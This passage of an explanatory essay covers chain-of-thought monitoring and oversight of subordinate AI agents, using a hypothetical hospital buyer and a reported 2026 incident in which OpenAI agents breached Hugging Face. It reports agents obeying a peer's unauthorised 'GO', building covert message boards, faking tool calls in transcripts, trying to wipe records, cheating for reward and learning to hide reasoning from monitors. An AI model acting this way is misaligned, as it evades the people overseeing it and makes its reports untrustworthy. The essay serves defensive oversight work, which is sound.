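OpenAI's penalty put direct pressure on the scratchpad, since the reward depended on the scratchpad itself. Developers also have more ordinary reasons to apply direct pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists rewards for scratchpads that are short, follow a certain style or contain nothing offensive. A company that shows scratchpads to its users also has to keep dangerous information out of them. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary by another model instead, which would let the agent go on writing freely. Such summaries make it harder for a hospital to oversee its agents, but they may help keep the original reasoning honest for whoever can read it.

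Training can put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. The same model writes the scratchpad and the answer, so training it to give answers that look good can also change how it reasons. If people see the reasoning before they choose between two answers, their preferences can also affect the reasoning.

Repairs can have a similar effect. OpenAI's staff used flags from the scratchpad reader to decide which faulty training tasks to fix first. The agent could still earn rewards for cheats that the reader missed. Baker and colleagues called this a very small pressure and had found no sign that it mattered.

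Developers usually push models to write briefly in order to cut costs. If they penalise long scratchpads, a model may learn to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. As of 2025, Baker and colleagues had not yet seen this cause trouble. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises a similar concern about messages between agents, because agents that train together under limits on tokens and turns have a reason to compress their messages in ways that outsiders find hard to read. METR found the messages in the Hugging Face incident difficult to interpret without a lot of context, but those agents had to fit their messages into directory names, so the incident is poor evidence about token limits in training.

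A hospital that pays for every token may also be tempted to tell its subordinate agents to reason briefly. Using a cheap first reader would be a safer way to save money than shortening the only text in which a subordinate might reveal its plans.

### Training agents to work as subordinates

Training can also affect whom a subordinate obeys. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI attributes its agents' deference to one another partly to training under a supervisor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes a related claim about how the agents came to communicate without permission.

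OpenAI trains its most capable models to start a few subordinate agents, give them tasks and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. Its review of past training found rare cases in which agents without this tool communicated anyway. Typically, one agent left itself a note in a shared system, and another found it and realised that other agents were present. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from training with the tool, where working with other agents helped. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, according to OpenAI's technical report.

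During the Hugging Face attack, an agent that was about to run code on the company's systems recognised that this was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent deferred to its peer and went ahead, treating the message as authorisation although the peer had no authority to give it.

One agent acted as a supervisor. It sent hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. A subordinate's ordinary job is to accept tasks from another model, so training for that job may plausibly make an agent too ready to accept them from anyone. But OpenAI's explanation rests on a review of old runs, and the company has not published a comparison with a similar model trained to work alone. Some agents also read the message board and refused to take part.

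The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that changing the training scheme would replace one problem with another. Agents that share every reward may defer to the group. If the reward depends on each agent's contribution, they may exaggerate their own work or hide it so that others can't take the credit. Competing agents may deceive and threaten each other. The foundation also argues that adding a model to grade agents for bad behaviour wouldn't solve this, because agents that still benefit from it will learn to do it more subtly or work together to hide it. This is a prediction about groups, based on the same reasoning as OpenAI's result with single agents.

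The foundation would worry less if the deference came mostly from training as subordinates than if agents had learned cooperation as a general way to earn rewards. A developer could change training as subordinates fairly easily. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The hospital's harness should also label each message with its sender and that sender's authority, so the ordering subordinate doesn't have to guess whether the e-mail subordinate may approve a purchase.

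### What the hospital can do after a flag

The hospital has five main ways to respond when its reader flags the price comparison. They differ in how much they reveal to the subordinate about what the reader checks.

| Response | What it achieves | What the subordinate can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | An explanation, and new reasoning for the reader to check | Little, if the supervisor asks the same question about ordinary jobs |
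| Pause the job | Time to check before any money is spent | That something may be wrong, unless pauses are routine |
| Limit access | The subordinate can keep comparing prices but can't pass a result to the ordering subordinate | Which action worries the hospital |
| Restart with a clean context | A new attempt without the old excuses or planted instructions | Nothing, if its memory and new assignment don't mention the flag |
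| Tell a person | A decision by someone outside the system | Nothing, if it can't read the log |

A question can reveal to the subordinate that someone reads its scratchpad, as "Why did you write that nobody would miss one supplier?" does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that models may start to hide their reasoning if they learn that someone monitors it, so the hospital should instead ask "Which price lists did you open?", which refers only to the subordinate's actions.

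The Hugging Face agents' behaviour gives another reason not to tell agents what led to a flag. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. They worked on faking their tool calls but did not alter their reasoning, even though the scorer they imagined could have read that too. An agent that learned which part of the record had exposed it might concentrate on altering that part next time.

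Hospital staff can be honest with a subordinate agent without telling it which sentence triggered a particular flag. The hospital's standing instructions can say that it may review the whole record and that subordinates should report problems.

A restart must not erase the old record. Some of the Hugging Face agents wanted to trigger a reset of their own working environments, which would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. METR found no evidence that they succeeded during the period it studied. The hospital should also quarantine any memory the subordinate wrote during the flagged job, because otherwise the new run may start with the same false claim about Supplier D.

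Retrying until the reader is satisfied can still let through bad comparisons that the reader can't detect. Suppose that out of ten attempts at a comparison, five are honest, four skip Supplier D openly and one skips it silently. Rejecting the four open cases reduces the share of bad comparisons from five in ten to one in six, but the scratchpad for the remaining bad one shows no sign of the omission. The hospital should therefore log every rejected attempt as a finding instead of treating the accepted one as proof that the problem has gone.

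These options also depend on who owns the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has "unilateral reach" only over a system in which it governs every agent. The hospital can restart its own price subordinate or require approval before it acts. If a supplier's sales agent behaves suspiciously, the hospital can only question it, stop dealing with it or complain to the supplier.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

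A flag does little good if the people who see it don't understand it or can't stop the job. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI said an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation. The leaders of the response did not know the message board was significant. Their staff closed one security hole and rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally erased the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. A hospital could make the same mistake by deleting a suspicious note from shared memory without finding out which subordinate wrote it and why.

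OpenAI has since connected its scratchpad monitors to alerts that can page staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

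The hospital could adopt the same default, since most glove orders can wait half an hour. If a ward is about to run out, a buyer could place a small order by hand while the larger one stays on hold. Someone with the authority to do this has to be on duty, and an order flagged at night should not go through just because nobody answers.

### What developers should preserve and disclose

The hospital's choices matter less if the developer's training has already made the model's scratchpads uninformative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers test how monitorable their models are, publish the results and methods with each model, and consider the results when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

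*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, examines five sources of evidence: behaviour, scratchpads, the model's internal numbers, memory, and training for honesty. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which current oversight could deteriorate. They judged that it probably would without intervention. They advise developers to track and report such changes, design systems that people can still oversee, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks.

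One such design choice is how agents store memory. Agents today mostly store notes as text, but future systems could store them as lists of numbers or learn by updating the model itself between sessions. The hospital's reader could then open every file and still not know what a subordinate had learned about Supplier B.

One possible fallback is to train models to confess to misconduct. Many of the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought that, with enough work, such training could become central to oversight. They disagreed about whether models would also confess in real use, since a model might learn to confess only when it thinks it is in training.

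Some of the tests are easy to run. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking an ordinary language model to rate scratchpads for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A hospital with an open-weight model could run this test after each update. But the penalised agent in OpenAI's experiment also wrote scratchpads that looked sensible, so a high legibility score would not rule out hidden intentions.

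*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers may have to intervene in training to keep reasoning monitorable, or train another model to translate it into readable text. Customers can't see these interventions, so before buying, the hospital should ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised anything in the scratchpad, whether it penalised length, and how monitorability has changed since the last version.

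### Whether findings should enter training

The strictest way to protect scratchpads would be to never use what a reader finds in them for training. Baker and colleagues come close to recommending this. They accept that light penalties improved their agent at first, but a developer without an independent check for cheating can't tell when a penalty stops correcting the agent and starts teaching it to hide its cheating. They think it may be safer to use scratchpads only for monitoring, even if the resulting models are somewhat less capable or more expensive to run.

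But a developer that finds misconduct and does nothing makes it more likely to happen again, because a reward teaches the agent to repeat whatever earned it. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. Removing only the flagged runs from training isn't neutral either, because cheating that left no trace in the scratchpad would still be rewarded.

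OpenAI has decided to increase correction by expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders also reward an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI doesn't specify whether they read scratchpads, which is the most important detail here. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says a developer might be justified in supervising the reasoning itself if that made a model much safer and reduced monitorability only slightly.

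Much of the conflict goes away if the scratchpad is used to discover a kind of misconduct and other evidence decides which runs to penalise. The aim is that

*P*(penalty | misconduct, admitted) = *P*(penalty | misconduct, not admitted)

where *P* is the probability of a penalty and "admitted" means that the agent wrote about the misconduct in its scratchpad. If a reader catches 95% of admitted cases and 60% of the others, and every catch leads to a penalty, an agent lowers its risk by 35 percentage points by keeping quiet. If the penalty depends only on a check of the agent's actions, it gains nothing.

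After the flag about Supplier D, the hospital could require a price or a stated reason for all six suppliers and have software check the log for six opened price lists. A subordinate that skipped one would fail this check no matter what it wrote. The hospital could safely use the check's result to train its own model, and the supervisor could keep looking for problems that no check covers yet.

This won't work for every kind of misconduct. No simple check of the log can show that a subordinate favoured Supplier B for a bad reason when B was also a defensible choice. The hospital can still block the order and tell a person, but it should be very reluctant to train on the scratchpad here. Some indirect pressure to hide would also remain, because people can write checks only for misconduct that someone has found.

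To check whether its agents are learning to hide, the hospital could have buyers redo a random sample of price comparisons by hand each month, without seeing the reader's verdicts. Suppose the reader's flags fall from 50 per 1,000 jobs to 5. If the buyers' findings fall by a similar proportion, the corrections are probably working. If the buyers still find as many bad comparisons as before, the subordinates have probably changed only what they write. A second model reading the same scratchpads couldn't replace the buyers, because it would see the same innocent-looking text.
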